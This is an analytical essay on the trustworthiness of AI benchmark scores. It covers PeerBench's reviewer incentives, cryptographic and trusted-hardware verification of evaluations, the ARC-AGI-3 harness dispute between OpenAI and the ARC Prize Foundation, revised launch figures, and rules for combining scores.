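Wohnig and colleagues want models to take tests in a sealed environment, but the PeerBench prototype sends the questions to the vendors' own online services. The companies being tested therefore receive questions that are hidden from the public, and could train their next models on them. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat a new model's first score as preliminary until PeerBench has retired every test older than the model.

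The contributor also holds the only records of the models' answers until other people inspect them. Reviewers rerun the scoring program on some of these records, which would catch a contributor who changed a score but not one who changed a model's answer. Model creators have signing keys on PeerBench, so they could make altered answers detectable by signing each answer.

### From ratings to weights

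The prototype calculates a test's weight as

max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation / 100))

Quality is the average of the reviewers' ratings, with ratings from reviewers with better reputations counting for more. The reputation in the formula is the contributor's, which grows with the number and quality of their submitted tests, plus bonuses for credentials such as a university email address. The maximum weight is 2, which requires perfect ratings and a reputation of at least 200. If the formula gives a negative number, the weight is 0 and the test doesn't affect any model's score.

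Suppose a contributor with a reputation of 100 submits a bad test, and three equally weighted reviewers each give it the lowest rating, −1. The formula gives −0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4, so the weight is 0. If two of the reviewers collude with the contributor and rate the test 2, while the honest reviewer still rates it −1, the quality is (2 + 2 − 1) / 3 = 1. The weight is then 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0, which is half of the maximum.

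A bad test can also gain weight from its contributor's good reputation, without any collusion. A test rated −1, −1 and 0 still gets a weight of about 0.13 if its contributor has a reputation of 200, whereas a newcomer's test with the same ratings would get 0.

One rigged test among a hundred makes little difference to the overall score, but ten can matter. Suppose two equally good models take 100 equally weighted tests. Each scores 50% on the 90 fair tests, but the ten rigged ones give one model 100% and the other 0%. Their overall scores are then 55% and 45%.

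Random assignment makes collusion harder. If 10% of a large pool of reviewers are colluding, at least two of a test's three reviewers will be colluders about 3% of the time. If 30% are colluding, this rises to about 22%. A new platform with few reviewers is the most vulnerable, because a handful of friends could make up 30% of the pool.

### How an honest reviewer can lose

PeerBench measures a reviewer's reputation by the correlation between their ratings and the final quality scores of the same tests. Reputation therefore ranges from −1, when the ratings always move opposite to the final scores, to 1, when they always move together. Wohnig and colleagues intend this to identify careless and malicious reviewers, but it can also penalize someone who notices a mistake everyone else has missed.

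In a hypothetical example, three reviewers rate four tests. Two tests look impressive but have wrong answers, and the other two are dull but correct. Two reviewers rate the impressive tests 2 and the dull ones 0 without checking the answers. The third finds the mistakes and rates the impressive tests −1 and the dull ones 1. If all three reviewers count equally, the impressive tests average 1 and the dull ones 0.33. The careless reviewers' ratings have a correlation of 1 with these averages, while the careful reviewer's have a correlation of −1, the worst possible.

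The careful reviewer would then have less influence over the next set of averages, which would make the consensus even less accurate. PeerBench can also remove reviewers with poor reputations and take money from those who systematically disagree with the consensus. An expert who expects this might give a flawed test a 2 only because the others probably will.

PeerBench shows reviewers the ratings others have already given the same test, so a third reviewer can copy the first two and earn a good reputation without reading a question. Even well-meaning reviewers may doubt their own judgment when two people disagree with them. At ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, the other reviewers' ratings are among the strongest predictors of whether a reviewer changes a score.

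PeerBench could hide ratings until every reviewer has submitted one. It could also include some tests with known mistakes and give reviewers credit for finding the mistakes, which would reward accuracy instead of agreement with other reviewers. Someone would have to write these tests, and reviewers would have to be unable to tell them from the others.

### Deposits, audits and the people behind PeerBench

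Wohnig and colleagues include some safeguards in PeerBench. Contributors and reviewers deposit money, which PeerBench can confiscate for misconduct and use to reward honest participants. A public source of randomness determines which questions reviewers see, so a contributor can't prepare a few good ones for inspection. After a test is retired, anyone can check it against the original hash and report problems.

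If 10 of a test's 100 questions are bad and reviewers see five at random, there is about a 58% chance that they see no bad ones. Publishing the questions exposes the rest, but only after the bad ones have affected the scores. Reviewers see the questions in a form that is hard to copy, such as an image, but they can still photograph the screen or retype the text.

Deposits deter people only if they expect to lose more by cheating than they would gain. Wohnig and colleagues don't set an amount. A vendor that wanted good publicity before a share sale could probably afford to cover a contributor's deposit many times over, and PeerBench could confiscate the deposit only if it discovered the leak. Wohnig and colleagues write that training on the tests is infeasible "if the validator behaves honestly", but a dishonest validator is one of the main threats. They don't claim to have solved these problems.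 They call their weight formula one possible version and ask other researchers to study the incentives and possible attacks on the system.

Two of the paper's fifteen authors, Ruben Wolff and Mikołaj Glinka, are the chief executive and chief technology officer of Forest AI. The company's website, *AI Validation Infrastructure*, advertises private evaluation data for fields such as insurance and medicine, and software that companies can use to test their own AI. Forest AI therefore stands to gain if people lose trust in public benchmarks. The website also advertises a "NeurIPS'25 validated methodology". This is an exaggeration, because NeurIPS, a major AI conference, accepted a position paper that argues for PeerBench's design but doesn't report a trial of it.

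Forest AI lists PeerBench as live, but it is hard to tell whether many people use it. Pkg Stats' *peerbench* lists 426 downloads of PeerBench's software kit, which was at version 0.0.12, without giving the period. The kit's documentation covers how to write, run and score a test, but not deposits, reputations or commitments. These features may exist elsewhere on the platform, but the downloads are not evidence that anyone has used them.

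### Testing models at different times

PeerBench may test two models months apart, which creates a problem that Wohnig and colleagues call temporal fairness. The later model may benefit from questions that leaked in the meantime, and contributors who have already tried a model can write tests that help or hurt it. They conclude that the fairest arrangement is to write the tests before the models come out, keep the tests secret, give them to all the models at once and never reuse them.

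PeerBench has two possible schedules for testing models. With immediate scoring, it tests a model as soon as the vendor asks. Vendors get quick results, and the platform can keep operating when contributors send in few new tests. But models submitted at different times take different tests, and a vendor's later models may have been trained on questions from earlier ones.

In synchronized evaluation, vendors register for a fixed window of, for example, 1, 2, 4 or 8 days. When the window ends, all registered models take the same secret test. This is fairer to the models in that window, but vendors have to wait, contributors have to keep producing new tests, and scores from different windows are hard to compare. Wohnig and colleagues want PeerBench to use both synchronized and immediate scoring and to label each score with the method used. The prototype prioritizes immediate scoring, which protects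 less well against leaks.

Testing the same older model in each window could help people compare scores across windows. Suppose model A scores 60% in January and model B scores 55% in March. If the older model scores 50% in January and 40% in March, the March test was probably about ten points harder, and B may be the better model. The older model can't have learned from either test if its vendor hasn't changed it since before January. The adjustment is approximate, because the March questions might be unusually hard for the older model but not for B.

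### Proving which model took the test

PeerBench also can't tell which model is behind a vendor's online service. A company could inflate its results by using a more expensive model, a risk that UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* mentions. Scores can also change with the numerical precision, the hidden instructions and the amount of reasoning that the vendor allows. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) says that customers of closed models can't check any of these.

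This is less of a problem for models whose weights are public. An evaluator can download the model and run it on a private computer, so the vendor doesn't see the questions or control the answers. Other evaluators can repeat the test later. Small rounding differences between computers may change some replies, but they probably won't change the average score much.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed using zero-knowledge proofs to verify evaluations of closed models in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. Such a proof can show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Here, the statement is that a model with certain fixed weights gave certain answers and therefore earned a certain score.

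The vendor first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works as a fingerprint. When the model answers a question, the vendor's computer also produces a proof, a file that encodes the calculation as a very large set of equations. The checker tests random combinations of the equations. If the vendor used different weights or changed the answer, some equations would be false, and the check would almost certainly fail. The checker never sees the weights and needs much less computing power than the vendor.

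The method of South and colleagues keeps the weights private but leaves the questions public. Someone worried about contamination would want the questions hidden. A proof can also hide them from the public, but whoever produces it normally needs both the questions and the weights. A vendor that won't share its weights therefore has to produce the proof itself, which means seeing the questions.

Producing the proofs still takes a lot of computation, though much less than it used to. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports tests of an earlier system, zkLLM. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes a newer system for models with public weights. Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports its results. The researchers used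 different hardware and proved slightly different things, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Producing the proof | Size of the proof | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 110 tokens per second | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds |

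Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a calculation as to perform it, and FlashProve needs about 72 to 94 times the usual GPU time. Few companies would accept this for every customer's request, but a benchmark involves far less computation. If a model used 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on each of the 2,500 public questions in Humanity's Last Exam, it would use ten million. At 110 tokens per second, one GPU would need about 25 hours to prove all of it. The real figure would be higher, because Anthropic measured the speed on stretches of 1,024 tokens and longer texts take more work per token. A game like those in ARC-AGI-3, in which a model may reason for a long time before each move, would take far longer to prove.

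These systems also replace models' usual decimal arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes some of the answers. With Sable, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5 has the same most likely next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. Accuracy changes less. Solberg found that two newer Qwen models' scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed by less than two percentage points. But Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies fully matched the most likely tokens of FlashProve's whole-number model. A vendor would probably have to run a special version of its model for the test, and the proof would apply to that version.

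FlashProve's main benchmark also checked only one token per request, but the researchers found no measurable loss of speed when they checked every token of the reply. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check the random choices a model makes when it writes, and a reply that the vendor has cut short still passes. Sable checks both, but its proofs gradually reveal information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model. Eight runs of Humanity's Last Exam would produce that many, at one proof per question. Solberg works for a company that develops a competing system, but these limits follow from how the two systems work, and Solberg acknowledges that FlashProve's proofs are smaller and hide the weights.

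Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, formally verified protocol and working code match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. Song claims to prove replies from models in their normal form, without the switch to whole numbers. That would be a major improvement, but Song is a single independent researcher, and one of the main demonstrations took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

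Checking a random sample of the calculation takes less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI*, the vendor commits to every intermediate result, then reveals those along a randomly chosen path through the model. For Llama 2, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and checking the sample took 12 milliseconds. But a single sample can miss a small change elsewhere, and the vendor has to reveal some of its weights each time.

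None of these proofs shows that a model hasn't trained on the questions. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats verifying training as a separate task from verifying tests and everyday use. In principle, a vendor could prove that it trained a model on a fixed set of data and that the questions weren't in it. But training a large model takes far more computing than testing it, so even a 50-fold overhead would be prohibitive.

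### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a protected area with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner can't read or tamper with. The processor can also sign a statement about which program is running there. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses these features to hide the questions from the vendor and the model's weights from the evaluator, which a zero-knowledge proof normally can't do.

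The evaluator and the vendor first check the signed statement to confirm that the protected area contains the program they agreed on. The evaluator then sends in the encrypted questions and scoring program, and the vendor sends in the encrypted model. The program runs the test and releases only the final score. The hardware signs a record that links this score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring program, and the record goes into a public log. If the vendor later serves customers from similar hardware, the customers can check that they are using the model that was tested.

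Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Amazon's hardware and a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit in the available memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the full version on an ordinary GPU. It also produced fewer than two tokens per second, while the GPU produced 202. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this seems to leave out part of the overhead. The paper lists prices of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the protected version and $0.12 for the GPU, a ratio of about 48.

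Most of this overhead comes from running the model without a GPU. Some GPUs now have similar protection, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that these could reduce it to about five times. But at the time, the protection didn't work across several GPUs, so it couldn't handle the largest models. A vendor could test a compressed version instead, and the hardware could certify how the vendor had made it, but the score would apply only to the compressed version.

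Trusted hardware also shifts trust to the company that makes it, in this case Amazon, which sells AI models itself. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such hardware, for example by observing small physical traces of its activity. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on hardware from several makers, so that people can choose which result to believe. This makes a false score less likely but a leak more likely, because an attacker who breaks into any one system can steal the questions or the weights.

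Outsiders would know that a certain model earned a certain score on a file with a certain hash, but not whether the file contained good questions. If 18% of the official answers were wrong, the hardware would still certify the score based on them. The evaluator would therefore still have to publish the questions eventually.

### Fixing the model and the test in advance

A dated fingerprint of a model would also help with contamination. If a vendor publishes the fingerprint on 1 June and somebody writes a question on 2 June, the model can't have trained on that question, and nobody has to take the vendor's word for it. But the writer may have designed the question to make that model look good or bad. The writer can rule this out by publishing the hash of the test before getting access to the model.

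A careful evaluation could therefore start with the publication of a hash of the test, then a fingerprint of the model. The vendor and the evaluator would then run the test in trusted hardware and publish the questions afterwards. The test's writer could still leak it before the vendor publishes the fingerprint, and the model could have been trained on very similar questions. A vendor could also test twenty versions of a model and announce only the best result, unless the public log recorded every run as soon as it began.

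This is technically possible today for small models, but it depends on vendors publishing fingerprints of the models they sell. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other AI laboratory plans to adopt FlashProve.

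## Running the test and reporting the score

Cryptography can show which model took which test, but a score also depends on the harness around the model. In July 2026, OpenAI publicly disputed the harness that the ARC Prize Foundation used for ARC-AGI-3. Five weeks later, the foundation tested OpenAI's newest model with two harnesses, and the scores differed by 37 percentage points.

### The games and the human baseline

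ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has up to seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has to discover that one key rotates a bucket, that another pours paint, and that the aim is to copy a pattern in the top left corner. Each game has several levels. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

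Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The foundation uses another 55 for the official scores of commercial models. It calls these semi-private because it doesn't publish them but has to send them to vendors' servers during a test. It reserves the last 55 for its own competition. Researchers elsewhere can therefore test their systems only on the public games, as *Schema* (2026) did.

The foundation tested members of the public at a center in San Francisco to measure how well people do. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. Participants had one attempt at each game and received a fee plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level.

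This is the basis for the foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games. The claim doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. On the public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All 10 people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

### How the score works

The foundation's scoring formula, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), rewards players for finishing levels in few moves, in line with Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they used and takes the median as the baseline. With an even number of people, it takes the slower of the middle two. If the baseline is h actions and the AI uses a, the level score is

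(h / a)²

An AI that uses twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that uses ten times as many scores 1%. The foundation squares the ratio of baseline actions to the AI's actions because it considered 50% too generous for taking twice as many. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this heavily penalizes systems that explore without a plan.

The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 counts twice, and so on. Levels that the AI doesn't finish count as zero. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions. An AI finishes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and its score for the game is

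(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) ≈ 0.11

or 11%, although it finished three of the five levels. The total score is the average over all the games. To save money, the foundation stops an AI on any level once it has used five times the human number of actions, when the level could earn it at most 4%.

The foundation changed two of these rules on 14 April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). It replaced the baseline for each level, the second-best person's result, with the median result because the second-best sometimes depended on a lucky early choice. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so very efficient play on some levels can make up for weak play on another in the same game. A game score still can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. ARC Prize estimates that the changes raised scores by about half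 a percentage point.

The published rules are inconsistent about the new maximum. The equation in the foundation's paper caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows a level score of 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, applies the cap after squaring. The difference can matter for a system close to 100%. If the system plays the first four of five levels at maximum efficiency, the paper's equation lets it use 68% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still get full marks for the game, while *VISTA*'s version allows only 20% more. Anyone checking a score near 100% needs the scoring program as well as the paper.

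The forum post *momom2's shortform* argues that the formula guarantees high scores for humans, penalizes anything below human level and hides anything above it. The claim about hiding performance above human level is largely right, because scores are capped. The claim that humans are guaranteed high scores is doubtful, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level, so many ordinary players would score far below 100%.

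The formula also counts only moves in the game. A model can think for an hour between two moves, or simulate the game in its own code, without losing points. A model that makes fewer moves than a human has therefore used less trial and error in the game, but hasn't necessarily done less work.

### OpenAI's objection

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1%. The foundation gave every model the same short instructions and no tools, and it carried each reply over to the next turn. It said this setup used no harness, but software that does these things is a minimal harness.

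The foundation kept the software simple because a harness can contain so much human advice about the games that the score reflects its designers' intelligence. It had asked researchers to build harnesses using three public games and then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that gains on games the designers had seen don't carry over to new ones. But by the foundation's own account, neither game was among those three, so the harness did help with one unfamiliar game, and the example is better evidence that harnesses help unevenly.

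The foundation initially attributed the low scores to the models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures found in 160 recordings. The models identified what a key did but didn't turn this into a general rule. They misidentified new games as old ones, such as Tetris or Breakout. When they solved a level, they often learned nothing that helped with the next.

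OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. Two employees looked for the cause, and OpenAI published their findings on 29 July as *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). They found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

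The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold about 42 pictures at most before Sol began to lose its record of what it had already tried.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning from one move to the next, and instead of deleting old messages, it used compaction, in which the model's service summarizes the earlier part of a long conversation. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text as before. OpenAI reported only the combined effect, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

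Some failures that the foundation had attributed to models may therefore have come from the harness. A model that can't see its earlier reasoning will have trouble carrying a lesson from one level to the next. But memory didn't explain the whole shortfall, because Sol still scored less than the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester on the same games.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored. The comparison doesn't show which model was better, because Sol's score is OpenAI's own result on the public games, while Opus 5's is an official result on the semi-private games.

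The Decoder also reports Chollet's reply to OpenAI. He ruled out any harness "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepted general settings that were available to all of a vendor's customers and had not been developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for each vendor could make comparisons less fair, but thought this was acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost. He added that the foundation had discussed compaction with OpenAI at length before the post appeared.

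### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September, the foundation published results for GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every vendor's model the same simple interface, and the model has to write down any information it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the vendor designed for its own model. For Astra, these were retained reasoning and compaction.

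ARC Prize ran both harnesses on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
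| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The adapter gave a better score at a lower cost than the Standard harness at every level of reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did much better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

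Oddly, the table shows that Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort when using the Standard harness. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. The foundation doesn't discuss this, but it would fit OpenAI's argument that the lost reasoning was a large part of the problem.

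Under ARC Prize's published testing policy, each score comes from a single run, so small differences between the adapter scores may be due to chance. The policy also limits the cost of each run on the semi-private games to $10,000, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says it shows only systems below this limit. Every Astra run in the table cost more, and the foundation gives no reason for the exception. If it enforced the limit for some models and not others, comparisons between them would be unfair even with the same harness.

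Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels, but the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. The foundation had paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

The foundation called the results a major milestone but repeated its warning that a near-perfect score doesn't prove AGI. It wrote of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

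Earlier in the year, the foundation had sounded more confident about what the benchmark could show, introducing its data on human players with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The two positions are compatible if a low score rules out AGI but a high score doesn't establish it. In that case, ARC-AGI-3 can no longer be used to tell whether Astra is AGI. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself.

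### Did OpenAI's complaint change the test?

The foundation's announcement doesn't mention OpenAI's July post, and the testing policy doesn't credit OpenAI. In the announcement, the foundation presents the two harnesses as answers to different questions and promises to report both from then on. The timing and Chollet's reply suggest that the complaint influenced the decision, but the foundation had already been discussing compaction with OpenAI and might have made the change anyway.

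Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI's competitors can do the same. Live Science describes the adapter as proprietary and "inaccessible to rival developers". The Next Web says the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call. This account fits the testing policy better, because the policy defines a Provider Adapter as a harness that uses the tested vendor's own memory features and doesn't restrict it to OpenAI.

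Anthropic presumably can't run Claude on OpenAI's servers with OpenAI's compaction, but under the policy the foundation could test Claude with whatever equivalent features Anthropic sells. The announcement gives adapter scores only for Astra, so readers can't use it to compare Astra with competitors tested this way.

### A common interface or normal use

The foundation argues for the Standard harness mainly because it makes models comparable. When every model gets the same interface, a difference in scores is more likely to come from the models. The foundation also believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with this interface, because the interface provides all the information needed to solve the games and lets the model keep notes. Outsiders can read these notes to study what information the model kept. With the adapter, even the foundation can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's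 service carries over.

OpenAI argues that a test should match how people use the model. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning and keeps that reasoning in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, so a test that deletes the reasoning runs the model in a way that hardly anyone uses it.

The foundation's comparison with people strengthens OpenAI's case. The testing policy requires the same procedure for people and machines, as far as possible, but the human testers did not have to forget their plans after each move. The notes in the Standard harness only partly solve this problem, because a model has to guess which of its thoughts it will need later.

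A common interface can also favor some vendors. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether the foundation had tested Sol through an older type of connection, without features that Claude's connection already had. If so, the two models had different amounts of memory under the same rule.

However, the adapter gives vendors more influence over the test. A company could design a memory feature that suits puzzle games and sell it to everyone. Chollet's rule would exclude a feature developed for ARC-AGI-3, but outsiders usually can't tell why a company developed something. Better memory helps with many other tasks, so the company could truthfully give another reason.

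The adapter score seems more relevant to a claim that Astra is AGI, because memory is part of any reasonable idea of general intelligence and OpenAI sells the memory features along with the model. The Standard scores are more useful for measuring progress between models. The Next Web treats the rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% as the like-for-like comparison. That comparison assumes the Standard harness works the same way as the official harness did in July, which the foundation's announcement doesn't specify.

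Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% is wrong because it attributes the effect of the newer harness to the newer model. The closest figure for Sol with retained reasoning and compaction is 38.3%, but it comes from OpenAI's own test on different games.

### Harness gains for Claude Opus 5

Other companies have reported even larger gains from harnesses. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of Claude Opus 5 with the company's software for building AI agents. The harness saved the history of each game in a file and let Claude search it and write programs to analyze it. Claude wrote 734 programs for 25 games and completed every level. Strands Agents compares its 99.95% with Claude's official score of 30.16%.

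The number of games matches the public set, but the official score comes from the semi-private set. The harness also gave Claude tools that the official test doesn't allow. The 70-point difference therefore combines the effects of better memory, extra tools and different games. Strands Agents published its code, so other people can repeat its test.

It is unclear whether the public or the semi-private games are harder. The foundation says in its paper that the public games are easier for both people and AI, but it says in its testing policy that they are harder and that semi-private scores should usually be higher. With the official harness, Sol did better on the public games, which is weak evidence for the paper's claim, since it comes from only one model.

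Strands Agents and The Next Web both report that Nvidia's harness enabled Opus 5 to complete every level. Neither says which games Nvidia used, so the result can't count as evidence about the semi-private games.

Systems can also easily practice on public games. The software company Agno discloses in *arc agi arcade* that its runs scoring 100% used what the agent had learned on earlier runs. Learning across runs could be useful in a product, but the resulting score no longer measures how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar game. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that a perfect score on them can be meaningless.

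More tools don't always help. A version of the OpenClaw harness with memory and code execution scored only 5.2% on the public games in May 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which mostly lists unverified scores. A harness's score depends on the model and on how well the developers fit the two together, so it is weak evidence about either one alone.

### OpenAI's changing launch figures

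OpenAI also changed several scores after publishing them. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the Astra announcement. OpenAI published the page shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrew it, and later restored it with different figures. Some figures had changed again by the following evening.

| Score | First version | Later on 3 September | 4 September |
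|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, rate of hallucinations (false statements) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, rate of hallucinations | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. It said it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate of what available models could do. It was considering restoring Sol's old ExploitBench score, because the new one came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. It would not say why it had withdrawn the page, except that the reason was unrelated to the scores.

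A few percentage points can matter a lot. Astra's hallucination rate fell by only 2.2 points, but that cut it in half. Fable's drop of almost ten points on FrontierMath Tier 4, which has 43 problems, corresponds to about four problems.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, suggested that "benchmaxxing", or repeating a test under different conditions to get a higher score, might explain some of the changes. They also criticized OpenAI's technical report on Astra for giving hardly any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He said that the model, harness and grading often change in the last days before a launch, but that companies should explain what changed when they revise a score.

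Several of the changes favored Astra, but OpenAI later reversed some of them, and it raised two scores for Anthropic's models on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI may have been trying to make Astra look better, or several teams may have been making hurried corrections. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI didn't attach a list of changes with reasons.

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score also changed, from 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists to 99.99% on the published page. The first figure matches the foundation's result for maximum effort, and the second is close to its 99.9% for high effort. OpenAI probably switched to the best result, since it states in a note on the page that the scores are the highest at any effort level.

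Reporting the highest score from several runs makes scores slightly too high, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a model performs equally well under six settings, and its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of two points. The best of six runs, one per setting, will typically be about 2.5 points above the model's true average. A competitor that publishes only one run gets no such advantage.

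### What a published score should include

Other people can check a score only if its publisher provides at least the following:

- the exact version of the model, its reasoning effort, and whether customers can use it
- the version of the benchmark, which set of items the testers used, and how many items it has
- the code for the harness, including its instructions, tools and memory, and whether its developers had seen the items
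- the scoring rule, with the source of any human baseline and the name of any AI model that graded the answers
- the number of runs, the results at every setting, and any limit on time, actions or money
- who ran the test and when, with a dated list of later corrections

Most of this would fit in a few sentences, such as these for OpenAI's best-known result: "The ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, with one run at each of six effort levels. It scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features, and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the foundation's common interface." A link could lead to the code, the costs and the scoring rule.

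Outsiders still couldn't repeat the official test, because the games are secret. They could run the foundation's published code on the 25 public games to see whether Astra gets a similar score, but this would cost several thousand dollars.

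## Combining many results into one AGI score

Even if OpenAI had reported all forty rows of its Astra results perfectly, readers would still have needed a rule for combining them into an overall verdict. People who agree on every score can reach opposite verdicts if they use different rules.

### What an average can hide

Suppose two models take tests in ten domains. Model A scores 100% in six and 20% in the other four, while Model B scores 62% in all ten.

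| Rule | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the scores and divide by ten | 68% | 62% |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the scores and take the tenth root | 52.5% | 62% |
| Harmonic mean | Divide ten by the sum of 1/score | 38.5% | 62% |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 20% | 62% |

If the pass mark for AGI were 65%, A would pass by the arithmetic mean and B would fail. If it were 60%, B would pass under every rule, but A would pass only by the arithmetic mean. The word "most" in OpenAI's charter suggests a further rule of counting the domains in which a system reaches the required standard. If that standard were 100%, A would reach it in six of the ten domains and B in none.

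Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean. Their results, with up to 10 points per domain, were as follows:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
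| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

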